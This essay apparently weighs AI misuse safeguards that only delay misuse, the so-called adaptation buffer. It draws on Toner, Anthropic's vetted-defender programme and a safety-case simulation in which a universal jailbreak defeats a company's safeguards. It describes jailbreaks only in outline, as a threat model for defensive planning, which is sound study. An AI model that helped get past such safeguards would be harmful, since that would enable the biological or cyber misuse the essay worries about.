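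The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards are worthwhile even if they only delay misuse. Its argument rests on what it calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know of or expect a dangerous ability and when malicious people can use it in practice.

The fullest case for this approach is Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Restricting that ability forever would therefore mean policing more and more people and computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the government had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

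Toner would lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of dangerous abilities and forecasting them sooner. Safeguards on hosted models help delay that spread. In cybersecurity, defenders could use the time to build better tools, help the operators of essential services improve their security, and plan for recovery after a major attack. In biology, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends reducing the harm that a given AI ability does once it has spread.

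Anthropic is already using its lead to give vetted defenders more help finding software flaws than the public gets. In October 2026 it gave additional vetted security teams access to Claude with reduced safeguards, after Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

The buffer may still be too short to fix most of the flaws found. The 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard came from about a year of searching, or 52 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need about seven years to fix the other 4,458 flaws already reported, while the lead over open models is only four to eight months. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because more than half of the ledger's entries appeared after early September and maintainers had had little time to respond. Still, a few months is more likely to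 be enough to protect the most important systems than to fix every reported flaw.

Armour and jammers may have bought time in a similar way in Iraq, and that time was valuable because other efforts were under way.

### When one success is enough

The most serious objection to relying on fast repairs is that a single catastrophe could outweigh years of good results. An army could lose a vehicle and continue the war, but one successful biological attack could kill thousands or millions of people. Toner acknowledges this danger, so the disagreement is mainly about how to respond to it.

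If attackers need only one success, the number of holes may matter more than the share of time they are open. Suppose each new hole has a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe, however briefly it stays open. The annual risk is then about 10% with 11 new holes a year and 56% with 81. In the earlier table, repairing holes twice as fast gave the same 33% share as making fixes twice as hard to get round. On this assumption, though, the annual risk is 56% with the faster repairs and 34% with the broader fixes.

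The assumption is too pessimistic if the attacker needs help for a long time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all of a company's safeguards. The risk took three months to rise above the company's limit, because novices needed time to carry out their plans. If the company could fix the safeguards or restrict the model within a month of noticing the danger, it would act in time.

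The paper presents these numbers as examples, not forecasts. They also depend on the assumptions that no novice succeeds in less than two weeks and that novices gain nothing from having more than three requests answered in a day. The simulation would therefore understate the risk from someone who could collect all the necessary instructions in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make where a few answers could cause great harm.

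A buffer also helps only if defenders can use it well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very good AI model for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. Defenders with a better model and a year's head start could still fail. Even without a cure, masks and disease monitoring could help against some biological threats, but they take time to put in place.

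Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together, but argues that trying to restrict access permanently would also fail and would threaten people's freedom. That is a good argument against permanent restrictions, but it doesn't make a fast patch adequate protection against the worst biological misuse. For that kind of misuse, companies have a better case for blocking too much at launch and loosening the safeguards later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.
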